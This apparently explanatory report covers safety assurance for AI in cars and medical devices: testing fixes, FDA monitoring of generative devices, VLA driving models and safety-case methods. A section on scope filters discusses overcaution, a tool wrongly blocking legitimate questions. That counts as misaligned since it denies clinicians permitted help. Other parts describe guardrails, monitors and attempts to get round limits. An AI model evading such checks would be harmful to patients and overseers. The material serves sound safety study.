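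Waymo's reply also provides some evidence. The company linked 12 citations from about seven weeks of autumn 2025 to the original fault, or 1.7 a week. There have been roughly 20 school weeks since March. If the schools and police enforced the law in the same way throughout, no citations in that time would, by the rule of three, put the rate below about 0.15 a week. However, not every illegal pass leads to a citation, and the first one Waymo found through its own monitoring did not.

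NHTSA's count and Waymo's reply could both be right. If most of the later incidents happened between November and March, the first repair was inadequate but something Waymo did afterwards worked better.

The November repair may also have removed the original fault, and the cars may have passed buses afterwards for other reasons. In the January case, the car stopped and asked for help, and a person gave the wrong answer. Passing the bus endangers children whatever the cause, so a company that has repaired one cause still needs to check whether the dangerous behaviour has gone.

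### How to test a fix

The simplest test is to replay the situations that caused the failure. Engineers should run it on the old software first, because if the faulty version passes, the test can't show that the new one is better. They then need to vary the situations, because a car that behaves correctly behind a school bus might still fail when it approaches the bus from a side street, as in Atlanta, or when a remote worker gives it a wrong answer.

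They also need to check that the repair has not made anything else worse, which engineers call regression testing. Waymo's cars now stay still for a school bus even if they calculate that they are blocking a priority vehicle, so the company has to test what happens when the vehicle behind is an ambulance. A fixed set of tests, like the protocol in an FDA plan, would have caught the original fault only if it included a stopped school bus that the car calculated it was blocking.

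For a classifier, the maker can run both versions on the same images and compare their outputs patient by patient. Here are invented results for 200 patients who have the disease.

| | New version finds it | New version misses it |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version finds it** | 168 | 6 |
| **Old version misses it** | 14 | 12 |

Sensitivity rises from 87% to 91%, but the new version misses six patients whom the old one would have found. If all six have the same unusual form of the disease, the update has introduced a fault that can't be seen in the overall sensitivity. The improvement is also uncertain. The two versions give different results for 20 patients, and if they were equally sensitive, the new one would still be correct for at least 14 of them about 6% of the time.

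Makers can also fool themselves by using the same test images too often. If a maker tries 20 useless updates and each has an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

Since no test covers everything, the maker has to be able to notice if the fault returns. If a fleet makes r illegal passes a day and the company notices a share c of them, its chance of noticing at least one within t days is

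1 − e^(−crt).

Suppose the cars meet 500 stopped school buses a day and pass one in 2,000 illegally, an average of one every four school days. A company that notices every case has a 95% chance of finding one within 12 school days. If it notices only one in five, it needs 60 school days, or about 12 weeks, to have the same chance.

Companies often install new software on part of a fleet first, so that a new fault affects fewer people. But this makes rare faults harder to find. With the update on a tenth of the cars, even perfect monitoring would take 120 school days for the same chance of finding this fault.

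### What the reporting rules would catch

NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes involving driving systems. One of these reports prompted NHTSA to investigate a Waymo that hit a child in Santa Monica. The rule covers only crashes, so companies don't have to report a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone. When NHTSA opened the school-bus investigation, its file listed no reports from the manufacturer and one from the media.

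Outsiders provided the missing information. Austin's school buses have cameras that record passing vehicles, and the district sent the evidence to the police. A city without such cameras would probably have found fewer violations, even if the cars drove the same way. If a rule required companies to report illegal passes and how many stopped buses their cars met, NHTSA could compare cities and software versions without relying on cameras or journalists.

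US device makers must report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions to the FDA. According to *AEGIS*, the agency's database of these reports can't capture a gradual decline in an algorithm's performance, because a decline isn't a reportable event.

Suppose an update lowers an eye-screening device's sensitivity from 87% to 80%. Among 1,000 people of whom 123 have the disease, it now misses about 25 instead of 16. Each of the nine additional patients it misses gets an ordinary negative report. Even if one of them later loses vision and a doctor investigates, the miss will seem unremarkable because the device is known to miss some patients.

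To find the decline, experts would have to check a sample of negative reports. With a specificity of 90%, about 2.0% of the negative reports were wrong before the update and 3.0% are wrong after it. The experts would have to regrade about 1,300 negative reports to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The maker could reduce that work by saving a set of graded photographs and running every new version on them before release, but this wouldn't reveal a decline caused by a change in the clinic's camera or patients.

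## Narrow products built on general-purpose models

A maker can test every new version of its device before release only if it controls when the device changes. It may not have that control if the device runs on a general-purpose model, one trained on broad data for many tasks, because another company often owns that model and can alter it.

Many of these products use generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content instead of selecting from a fixed list of results. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA's device centre sees generative devices as different from older AI devices because they accept open-ended inputs and can respond differently to similar ones. They also change whenever someone alters the model, its instructions, its guardrails or the user interface, and the limits of their intended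 use can be unclear.

### A narrow label on a broad model

The eye-screening device IDx-DR can only screen eyes. By contrast, if a company sells a general image-and-text model as a tool for drafting chest X-ray reports, the model can still suggest a drug or interpret a blood test. The label limits what the company may promise, but the software stays within the labeled use only if the company adds instructions or guardrails that work.

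Those guardrails are harder to test because a language model can give different answers to the same question. The model calculates a probability for each possible next word and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If a question gets a dangerous answer 3% of the time, a tester would have to ask it about 100 times for a 95% chance of seeing one. A maker can remove much of this variation by having the model always pick the most probable word, but rewording the question may still change the answer.

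A product can also exceed its scope without a user prompting it to. The Norwegian Directorate of Health gives the example of software that summarises a patient's conversation with a clinician and adds a false diagnosis that neither of them discussed.

One solution is to have the language model handle the conversation and simpler software make the clinical decisions. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a product from the company UpDoc that works this way, with a fixed protocol making the decisions. The FDA cleared the product in December 2025. Engineers can check every branch of a fixed protocol, but a model that misunderstood a patient could still pass it a wrong number.

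Sources disagree about whether any generative AI device is on the US market. The Congressional Research Service wrote in 2026 that the FDA did not appear to have authorised one, and MedTech Dive reported that no device on sale uses the technology in a regulated way. The disagreement may be about whether a language model in front of a fixed protocol counts as a generative AI device.

### The FDA's two axes of risk

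On 18 August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, changes no policy, and leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to do what the paper discusses.

The FDA proposes to judge each function of a device on two axes. The first is what the software does, which ranges from giving information, such as a cardiovascular risk score, to acting alone. In between, it may push the user towards an action, such as going to an emergency department, or, at a higher level, act under a clinician's supervision. The second axis is how much harm could follow from relying on a wrong output. These two axes are close to autonomy and efficacy in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's ratings of AI agents.

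Innolitics reports several of the FDA's examples. Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy carries little risk, while advice on adjusting an insulin dose carries much more, even though the software still only gives information. Software that prescribes antibiotics on its own for a confirmed strep infection ranks lower in risk than software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke on its own.

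The FDA would look at what an output does in practice. Adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction does not make it less directive. Reviewers would also consider how realistic conversations develop, since a conversation that begins with general information can end with a recommendation. Sending everyone to the emergency department would count as a harm, as would failing to send someone who needed to go.

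### Testing a device like a doctor

Digital Health Insights quotes the FDA as saying that, for generative devices, "it may be unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input". The agency therefore suggests a competency assessment modelled on the training of doctors, who can't be tested on every patient they will meet either.

The assessment would begin with benchmarking, which means running many test cases without patients. The maker would test the finished product, since the underlying model may behave differently without the product's instructions and guardrails. The FDA lists ten elements in four groups, and a maker would choose those that suit the device.

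| Group | What the tests would cover |
|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies, staying within scope, expressing uncertainty |
| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge, gathering information, calculating doses, communicating |
| Generalisability | Consistent answers over repeated runs and rewordings, performance in different groups of patients |
| Agentic conduct | Planning within limits, noticing errors in other software, stopping for a person before an irreversible step |

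Clinical confirmation would follow. In order of increasing rigour, the maker could use past patient data, run the device silently alongside normal care, test it on trained actors, have clinicians judge its output on real cases, or run a prospective study, which not every device would need. Where a question has no single right answer, the maker could compare the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician.

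The analogy with doctors is limited because an examiner can assume that a doctor who handles a difficult kidney case can also convert grams to milligrams, but a language model may manage the first and fail the second. Testing the elements separately helps, but not if the model has already seen the questions. For example, a model whose true accuracy is 80% will score 86% on a public test if 30% of the questions were in its training data and it gets all of those right.

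Even if a device performed as well as the median clinician, a second copy couldn't give a useful second opinion, because it would tend to make the same mistakes.

### Monitoring a model that someone else controls

The FDA discusses three ways to monitor a device after release. The maker could repeat the benchmarks, independent clinicians could review a sample of real inputs and outputs, and software could check for drift in performance. The agency also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards.

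Innolitics strongly favours that trade, because a pre-release study covers only one version and one group of patients, and its cost can bankrupt a company. Innolitics has a commercial interest in the matter, since it sells regulatory and engineering services to makers of such devices. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the FDA has been reluctant to make this trade in the past.

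The trade is reasonable where errors are mild and someone soon notices them, such as the wrong cream for a rash. It is much riskier where errors are hidden or irreversible. An eye-screening device could become considerably less sensitive without any clinic noticing, and monitoring can't undo a fatal bleed caused by a stroke treatment.

Monitoring also has to cover changes the maker didn't choose. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) points out that a supplier's model can affect when a product refuses to answer. A supplier that tightened its rules on violent content could therefore stop a drafting tool from describing a stab wound. The Legal 500's *What Investors Should Be Asking Before They Fund An AI-Enabled Medtech Company* (2026) adds that a supplier may restrict health care uses, discontinue the model or cut off access.

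The simplest protection is a contract that keeps the product on a fixed version until its maker has tested the next one. This works only while the supplier keeps the old version running. Innolitics has also proposed nightly tests to catch unannounced changes. Suppose a device normally gets 2% of cases wrong, and the maker runs 500 new cases every night and investigates if there are 17 or more errors. If an update doubles the error rate, the maker has nearly an 80% chance of noticing on the first night. If nothing has changed, there will still be a false alarm about once in 40 nights. But if an update only ruins the device's answers about a condition that appears in one case in 500, the expected number of errors rises from 10 to about 11, and the maker probably won't notice.

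The FDA expects the device maker to evaluate the finished product, regardless of who built the model. It suggests voluntary master files, in which a supplier would give the agency confidential information about a model, such as where its training data came from and how it fails in health care. Device makers could then refer to the file in their applications. The FDA recognises that suppliers have little incentive to disclose this information. A file also would not authorise the model for any use.

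### Agentic devices

Some generative systems can plan and carry out multi-step tasks, or operate other software. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA proposes no separate framework for these agentic systems but asks whether they need extra tests and oversight.

Small error rates add up over a long task. If an agent reads a record, orders a test, books an appointment and so on through ten steps, and gets each one right 98% of the time, it will complete only about 82% of tasks without a mistake. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that such systems also leave fewer opportunities for human review. Requiring a person to approve each irreversible step would restore some of those opportunities, as long as that person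 has the time and information to refuse.

### Criticism of the FDA's approach

According to Covington, the FDA doesn't explain which generative functions count as medical devices, what evidence it would expect at each level of risk, or how the two axes relate to the three legal classes of device. A developer could therefore place its product on both axes and still not know which studies to run.

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include device makers and model suppliers, supports the two axes in principle. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asks for clear criteria and worked examples, because the line between informing someone and directing them is not obvious. It also warns against sharp boundaries between categories. If a slightly less directive sentence spared a company an expensive trial, the company might rewrite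 the sentence without making the device any safer.

The Chamber also objects to the idea of "competency" because it implies a general ability like a person's. It prefers tests of the specific tasks a device performs. Such tests give clearer results, but they are incomplete when users can type anything, because a list of intended tasks omits the questions users shouldn't ask. The FDA's tests for staying within scope would cover some of those questions, so a maker needs both kinds of test.

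The FDA suggests that functions aimed at patients may be riskier because patients often can't recognise a wrong answer. The Chamber replies that the risk depends on what happens between the output and the treatment, including whether a qualified person reviews the output. That is right in principle, but in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, even experienced radiologists often accepted wrong suggestions. A clinician's review should lower the estimated risk only as far as tests show that clinicians catch errors.

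Lenz questions how new the approach is, because benchmarking and clinical confirmation largely correspond to the verification and validation that device makers already do. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*, reports that the trade association AdvaMed had argued earlier that the FDA's existing powers were enough for generative AI, while the American College of Radiology wanted new pathways.

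The FDA has received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Covington expects formal policy to take months or years, and notes that the FDA authorised the first change control plans for AI devices before it had written guidance on them. Decisions on individual products may again come before formal guidance. Congress could also intervene. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* describes a discussion draft that would let the FDA review software changes on a rolling basis and define which AI products it oversees.

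### A question outside the label

Suppose the X-ray drafting tool is labeled for the heart and lungs of adults. A radiologist notices a faint line on a rib and asks the tool whether it is a fracture. The underlying general-purpose model can produce an answer, but the company has never tested it on fractures.

If the tool refuses, it stays within its scope. The radiologist loses little, because she can examine the rib herself. A junior doctor alone at night may be less able to, and might assume the rib is normal because the draft never mentions it.

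If the tool answers with a warning that fractures are outside its label, the radiologist still has the answer in front of her. Suppose radiologists find 85% of rib fractures on their own. When the tool correctly reports a fracture they find 95%, but when it wrongly reports none they find only 50%. With s as the tool's sensitivity, they will find

0.95s + 0.50(1 − s)

of the fractures, which is better than 85% only if s is above about 78%. A good warning might make them more sceptical and raise the 50%. But the company has measured none of these numbers, so it can't know whether the answer helps. The warning changes the wording, while the tool is in practice assessing fractures.

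The tool could instead pass the case on. It might add "left sixth rib: not assessed" to the draft and prevent anyone from signing the report until a radiologist records a finding. It could also send the image to software authorised to detect fractures. This takes some time, but the rib still gets assessed.

The tool has to pass the case on regardless of what the model detects. If it forwarded only the images in which the model found a fracture, it would be sorting patients by fracture risk, and doctors would soon treat the absence of a referral as evidence against a fracture. A company that wants the tool to sort patients this way should test that function and add it to the label.

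A product stays within its scope if it refuses an out-of-scope case or passes it on, and passing it on is safer when the user can't judge the image. Answering with a warning widens the scope without evidence to support it.

Both safe responses depend on recognising that a question is out of scope. Suppose 200 of 10,000 questions are out of scope, and a filter catches 95% of them but also blocks 3% of legitimate questions. It will let 10 out-of-scope questions through and block 294 legitimate ones, so about three in five of its blocks will be mistakes. Doctors who are wrongly blocked too often may learn to reword their questions until the tool answers. The FDA's proposed scope tests count excessive refusal as a failure for this reason, and also cover deliberate attempts to get round the limits. The company would have to filter the drafts as well as the questions, because the model can mention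 a fracture that nobody asked about.

### Vision-language-action models in cars

A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and words into driving actions. It converts small patches of each image, and the words of any instruction, into lists of numbers. A neural network processes these lists together and produces a planned path, often with a written explanation.

Training on a broad range of images and text may help a vision-language-action (VLA) model handle rare scenes, such as a handwritten sign that closes a road. It also exposes the car to new kinds of input. A robotaxi passenger normally chooses a destination, but someone in a car with a VLA might tell it to overtake the truck ahead. The model's written explanation may reassure passengers, but it doesn't prove that the model chose the path for the stated reason.

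Commercial systems have begun to use related models. The Chinese carmaker Li Auto started installing what it calls a VLA model in customers' cars in 2025. It is a driver-assistance system, so the driver has to check what it does. Waymo said in December 2025 that its software included a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini, and that software on the car also validated the planned paths. A software check like this is independent only if it doesn't rely on the same model to detect what is on the road. Both descriptions come from the companies themselves.

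### A safety case for SimLingo

SimLingo is a research vision-language-action (VLA) model that drives in a simulator using only a camera. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) used it in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* to develop templates for safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

They began with hazard analysis and risk assessment, a standard car-industry method. They listed five functions, including interpreting camera images and rejecting dangerous instructions, and nine situations, such as crossing an intersection, overtaking and reversing. They then worked out what could happen in each situation if a function failed, and rated how severe, likely and controllable the result would be.

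The new hazards come from passengers' instructions. If a passenger tells the car to reverse, it might do so without checking and hit a pedestrian. Instructions to turn, accelerate, overtake or hurry through a yellow light can be dangerous in the same way. A list of banned phrases would not solve this, because "reverse" is harmless in an empty car park.

Yu and colleagues also extended the method to cover safe instructions and their expected results. A car that refused every instruction would never obey a dangerous one, but it would also ignore a passenger who told it to stop. They therefore have two templates, one for arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions and one for arguing that it accepts suitable ones.

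Both support the main claim that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use. The claim applies only within CARLA, a driving simulator, and assumes that vehicles and pedestrians behave randomly. Even the argument for accepting safe instructions refers partly to the simulator's scoring, since a car that ignores them may collect too many penalty points to reach its destination.

The most important evidence missing from the text of the paper is how often SimLingo obeyed a dangerous instruction or refused a safe one. If SimLingo refused all 3,000 dangerous instructions in a test, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that it obeys fewer than one in 1,000. Testing each of the nine situations that thoroughly would take 27,000 runs, which is feasible in a simulator. But the results would be weak evidence of how it would perform with a real camera facing the sun, or around real people, who don't move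 at random.

Yu and colleagues leave ambiguous and adversarial instructions, conflicting perceptions, and uncertainty to future work. Ambiguous instructions would probably come up on ordinary trips. For example, a passenger who says "pull over here" beside a cycle lane may mean the exact spot or the next safe place.

A car's output is easier to check than a drafting tool's because it is a path, which a separate monitor can check whatever the passenger said. The minimum-distance rule developed at Mobileye, for instance, would apply equally to a path from a VLA. No comparable formula can identify a sentence that goes beyond a medical label. The car's monitor, however, enforces only the rules engineers have given it. If a passenger told the car to drive past a stopped school bus, the path might keep a safe distance from everything the sensors detected and still be illegal and dangerous.

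## The safety case: claims, arguments and evidence

Safety cases like the one for SimLingo combine claims about a system, evidence such as test results, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claims.

Other documents contain some of this material without the argument. A test report gives results, such as a sensitivity of 87.4%, but readers must decide whether that is good enough for a particular clinic. A certificate records an official body's decision that a product meets its rules. A risk file lists hazards, the maker's estimate of each risk and the measures against it. A safety case can cite all of these, but its author also has to explain why the tests were realistic, why the list of hazards is complete enough and why the remaining risk is acceptable.

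*The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) traces the safety case to British rules of the 1980s that made operators of hazardous chemical sites explain in writing how they dealt with the risks. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) lists nuclear energy, air traffic control and medical devices among the industries where standards or regulations now require safety cases.

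### One claim about a pedestrian detector

Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). For example, the hypothetical shuttle has an operational design domain (ODD) that permits rain of up to 10 mm per hour, by day and by night. Its maker wants to claim that the pedestrian detector is adequate in this ODD.

| GSN element | Shape | Content in this example |
|---|---|---|
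| Goal (the top claim) | Rectangle | The pedestrian detector is adequate in this ODD |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | The ODD itself; "adequate" means finding at least 99% of pedestrians before they are within 25 metres |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | The shuttle never exceeds 30 km/h and starts to brake within half a second of a detection |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | Argue separately for each combination of light and rain |
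| Justification | Oval marked J | Darkness and rain impair the camera more than anything else in this ODD |
| Sub-goals | Rectangles | The detector is adequate on dry days, on rainy days, on dry nights and on rainy nights |
| Solution (the evidence) | Circle | Test results for each combination |

The safety case depends on the assumed top speed as much as on the test results. On a wet road, with braking of 4 metres per second squared, the shuttle needs about 13 metres to react and stop from 30 km/h, so detection at 25 metres leaves a good margin. If the company raised the top speed to 50 km/h, the shuttle would need 31 metres, and the same detector would no longer be adequate.

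The diagram also shows where evidence is missing. This company never tested the shuttle in moderately heavy rain at night, so the sub-goal for rainy nights has nothing beneath it and is marked with a diamond in GSN. A test report could list only passes without mentioning that combination.

A tidy diagram can still contain a bad argument. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues point out in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) that GSN gives little guidance on whether the evidence is good enough, and that engineers sometimes draw the diagram to document decisions they have already made.

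### AMLAS: a case for a component that learns

Engineers can trace each part of a conventional program to a written specification. A neural network learns from examples, so its training data determines much of what a specification would otherwise define. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) therefore sets out a six-stage method, developed at the University of York, that gives developers a template argument to fill in at each stage. Paterson and colleagues illustrate the stages with a detector for stop signs.

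| Stage | What the engineers produce | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the component, derived from hazards of the whole vehicle | Detect a sign on the car's path in 95% of frames within 80 metres; report a nonexistent one in under 1% of frames; place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable targets for the model's accuracy and robustness | Mean average precision of at least 0.90 across set ranges of rain, fog, glare and other conditions |
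| 3. Data | Separate data for development, internal tests and verification, with reasons to consider them suitable | Only signs found on UK roads, each completely inside its labelled box |
| 4. Learning | The model, internal test results and a log of design decisions | A network that starts from one trained for an autonomous truck |
| 5. Verification | Results on data that the developers have never seen | Extra images of partly hidden signs in fog and low light |
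| 6. Deployment | Test results on the final hardware, and a plan for monitoring assumptions | Repeated tests after the engineers compress the model to fit the car's computer |

The requirements in stage 1 depend on what the rest of the car does with the detector's output. Suppose the camera supplies ten frames a second. At an error rate of 1% per frame, the detector would report a nonexistent stop sign about every ten seconds, so the car can't brake each time. If the software waits for three reports in a row and the errors are independent, a false stop occurs only about once in 28 hours of driving. But a detector that mistakes an advertising board for a stop sign will probably do so in every frame, so waiting doesn't help. The safety case therefore needs evidence about how long errors last, which a per-frame error rate doesn't provide.

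The translation in stage 2 is also easy to get wrong. Mean average precision is a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many real objects a detector finds, how many of its reports are right and how well its boxes fit. A detector that raised no false alarms but found only 92% of the signs could score about 0.92. That is above the target of 0.90, but if all the test signs were within 80 metres, the detector would fail the original requirement of 95%. Paterson and colleagues say that engineers must justify the 0.90 by showing that it satisfies the requirements from stage 1. This example suggests the engineers would need a separate target for missed signs.

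For stage 3, the researchers list six features of the driving environment with three or four levels each, which makes 1,728 combinations. Some of these can't occur, but the engineers are supposed to find images of all the others. In the example, they have too few images of heavy rain and add artificial ones, so they also need evidence that artificial rain affects the detector the same way real rain does.

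Data labels can be as important as the images. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study in which the same model made 30% fewer errors when three retinal specialists settled their disagreements about labels through adjudication instead of a majority vote.

In stage 5, verifiers who are independent of the developers look for realistic ways to make the model fail. They can also use mathematical proof, but current techniques can't handle many of the large networks that companies use. A proof may also have little bearing on real conditions. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a proof that a network keeps its answer when the pixels of one image change very slightly, which is almost no help in judging how the network will perform in rain.

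AMLAS has been useful in medicine as well as driving. One team applied it to software that supports the diagnosis of prostate cancer. During deployment, the team discovered a hazard it had missed at the design stage. The software could classify a sample correctly but mark too little of the tissue. A doctor who trusted the markings might then underestimate the extent of the disease, although a test of the classifications alone would count the result as correct. After discovering the hazard, the team went back to its original hazard analysis.

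The method mainly covers models that learn from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts its six stages to software that learns by trial and error. The method is harder to apply to large language models. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, argue that developers discover what such models can do only after training, and that a supplier may update the model outside the product owner's control. A newly discovered capability or a supplier's update could invalidate a finished safety case.

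### SACE: the component in its vehicle and setting

An AMLAS case rests on the assumption that the vehicle's engineers have given the component the right safety requirements. If they overlooked a hazard, the case can be complete without including it. York's companion method, set out in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), covers this earlier work. It starts from the claim that the whole system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life.

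The method has eight stages:

1. Define the operating context, including the ODD and the tasks the system performs by itself.
2. Identify hazardous scenarios, including those that result from the system's own decisions.
3. Write a safe operating concept, which specifies how the system must behave to prevent harm in those scenarios.
4. Turn the concept into safety requirements.
5. Show that the design meets the requirements.
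6. Find failures that could make the design hazardous, and deal with them.
7. Show that the system remains safe if it leaves its operating context.
8. Verify the finished system.

For the shuttle, the hazardous scenario might be a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van. The operating concept could require the shuttle to slow down beside parked vans and stop for anyone who steps out. The engineers would then divide that job among the detector, the planner and the brakes. AMLAS starts from the detector's share. If the shuttle also has a lidar that detects pedestrians independently, the engineers may be able to set a less strict requirement for the camera.

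Stage 7 is especially relevant to Waymo's flood recall. Engineers who follow it must show that a vehicle can recognise the edge of its operating context and has a strategy for reducing risk beyond that edge. For a robotaxi whose context excludes floods, they would need evidence of what the car does when it reaches deep water and a plan to suspend service during storms.

SACE covers a single autonomous system during development. A company could follow it for one car without examining what happens when a whole fleet waits for remote staff at once, as in the San Francisco power cut. Hawkins and colleagues also leave the definition of "sufficiently safe" to others, since it involves ethical and legal questions about which risks people should have to accept.

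### Standards for driving systems

UL 4600, which the US safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories published in April 2020, sets rules for the safety case of a vehicle without a human driver. It contains no tests such as stopping from a set speed within a set distance, and it doesn't tell makers which sensors to use. "We're standardizing the safety case," said Koopman, the standard's lead technical contributor, in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*.

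Most of the first edition's 281 pages list things for the maker to consider, from lightning striking a moving vehicle to black tyre treads that are hard to detect on a freshly paved black road. Each has a grade, the lowest of which is "recommended", and makers can leave out those that don't apply to their vehicle. The standard suits a technology that companies build in many different ways. But two companies can both conform with evidence of very different quality, so a city learns much less from conformity than it would from a measured stopping distance.

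UL 4600 works alongside standards that deal with particular sources of danger.

| Standard | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems | A broken cable cuts off a camera |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards that arise without a fault, because perception, decisions or the specification fall short | The Cruise car misjudged a frontal collision as a side impact |
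| ISO/TS 5083 | The design, testing and monitoring of whole driving systems, particularly at Levels 3 and 4 | A car with nobody at the wheel has to reach a safe stop by itself |

The Cruise example shows why ISO 26262 is not enough for a driving system. Investigators found no fault behind that collision, so even a perfect search for faults would not have prevented it. According to Chen and colleagues, ISO/TS 5083 is for cars that can't rely on a driver to step in, and it builds on both of the other standards. In *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan (2026) add that it covers cybersecurity and monitoring after release, and they recommend using it with UL 4600.

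### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod

People who write safety cases usually want permission to sell or operate something. They are open to confirmation bias, the tendency of people who set out to support a conclusion to notice evidence that favours it and overlook the rest. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is probably the most prominent critic of safety cases on this and other grounds, according to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025). Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, says that it may be impossible to produce a case free of this bias. Some of AMLAS's own developers take the objection seriously. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject the complaint that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but they call the risk of confirmation bias a credible criticism.

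The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2013) explained in *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety* that leaking fuel had ignited on a hot pipe. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*, the manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up the aircraft's safety case, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

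The official review led by Charles Haddon-Cave, published in 2009, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that it had missed the key dangers. In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed "prior assumptions of safety" among the faults of the military's safety cases. An engineer who assumes that an aircraft is safe because of its long service record has little reason to search hard for fuel near hot pipes.

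MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* reports that the review identified the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident. But the accident is better evidence against bad safety cases than against the method. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep the method but rename safety cases "Risk Cases", to remind authors that their job was to manage risk. The government accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations but rejected the new name, according to the military's aviation safety regulator (UK MAA, 2014).

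### Looking for reasons to doubt

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby try to counter confirmation bias in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which requires a systematic search for defeaters, or reasons to doubt some part of the case. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds. For the shuttle's detector, they might be:

- A rebutting defeater suggests that a claim is false. For example, in a night test in the rain, the detector found only 93 of 100 pedestrians.
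- An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence. Perhaps everyone who played a pedestrian in the tests wore a reflective jacket.
- An undercutting defeater attacks the reasoning between the evidence and the claim. The detector may have passed with every combination of light and rain, but nobody considered low sun reflecting off a wet road.

The company can refute a defeater with new evidence, repair the detector, narrow the ODD or openly accept the remaining risk. Authors can also write a counter-case, an argument that the system is unsafe. The aim is to challenge the safety case so thoroughly that no credible new information would overturn its conclusion.

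This gives engineers a reason to look for problems, which an ordinary safety case doesn't. It still depends on their knowledge and honesty, because a team can fill a diagram with doubts that are easy to answer. Chen and colleagues, who build on Assurance 2.0, list confirmation bias and the practical handling of defeaters among its remaining problems.

UL 4600 requires an independent assessment as well as the company's own audit. The assessor may be an employee of the company, though Koopman recommends an outside organisation, and the company doesn't have to make the result public. The Nimrod had an independent adviser too, so independence is of limited value unless the assessor has the time to find problems and the authority to delay the product.

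### Cases too large to check

Haddon-Cave also complained of "bureaucratic length" and obscure language. Safety cases for AI could easily have the same problem. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a single component, a pedestrian detector for automatic emergency braking, and reports that the method produces 34 separate documents, datasets and other items of evidence. A safety case for a robotaxi would have to cover many learned components.

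The number of arguments also grows quickly. Wagner and Carlan have published the top nine levels of a template for self-driving vehicles. If each claim had only two sub-claims, the ninth level would contain 256 claims, and an assessor who spent half an hour on each would need 16 working days for that level alone. A company that releases new software every few weeks could not repeat that review for every release.

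According to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*, the Nimrod Review recommended shorter safety cases that the organisation writes itself and its staff can understand. Wagner and Carlan propose linking each claim to the latest test results, so that software can identify which parts of the argument a change affects. This would greatly reduce the work of checking an update. But the software can only compare a result with a limit that someone has already chosen, so a person still has to judge whether the limit and the test were right.

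### False precision

Some researchers try to calculate how confident a reader should be in a case's conclusion. Suppose the top claim needs 20 sub-claims to be true, and engineers are 99% confident in each. If the doubts are independent, the engineers' confidence in the top claim should be 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. If one bad dataset is the only thing that could make any of the sub-claims false, their confidence should be 99%. The result depends on how the doubts are related, which the engineers probably don't know. The 99% is also a judgment, and the calculation leaves out any sub-claim they forgot.

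*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (NASA, 2016) found little evidence that any of the techniques would give trustworthy results in practice. Proponents usually offered an example in which the technique gave a plausible answer, rather than a controlled experiment or a study of past cases.

This objection applies when someone combines statistics with opinions and reports a single percentage. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) notes that Bloomfield and Rushby likewise hold that no single measurement can express confidence in a case. The objection doesn't apply to an upper bound on a crash rate, because that number comes from counted crashes and miles, and readers can check its assumptions.

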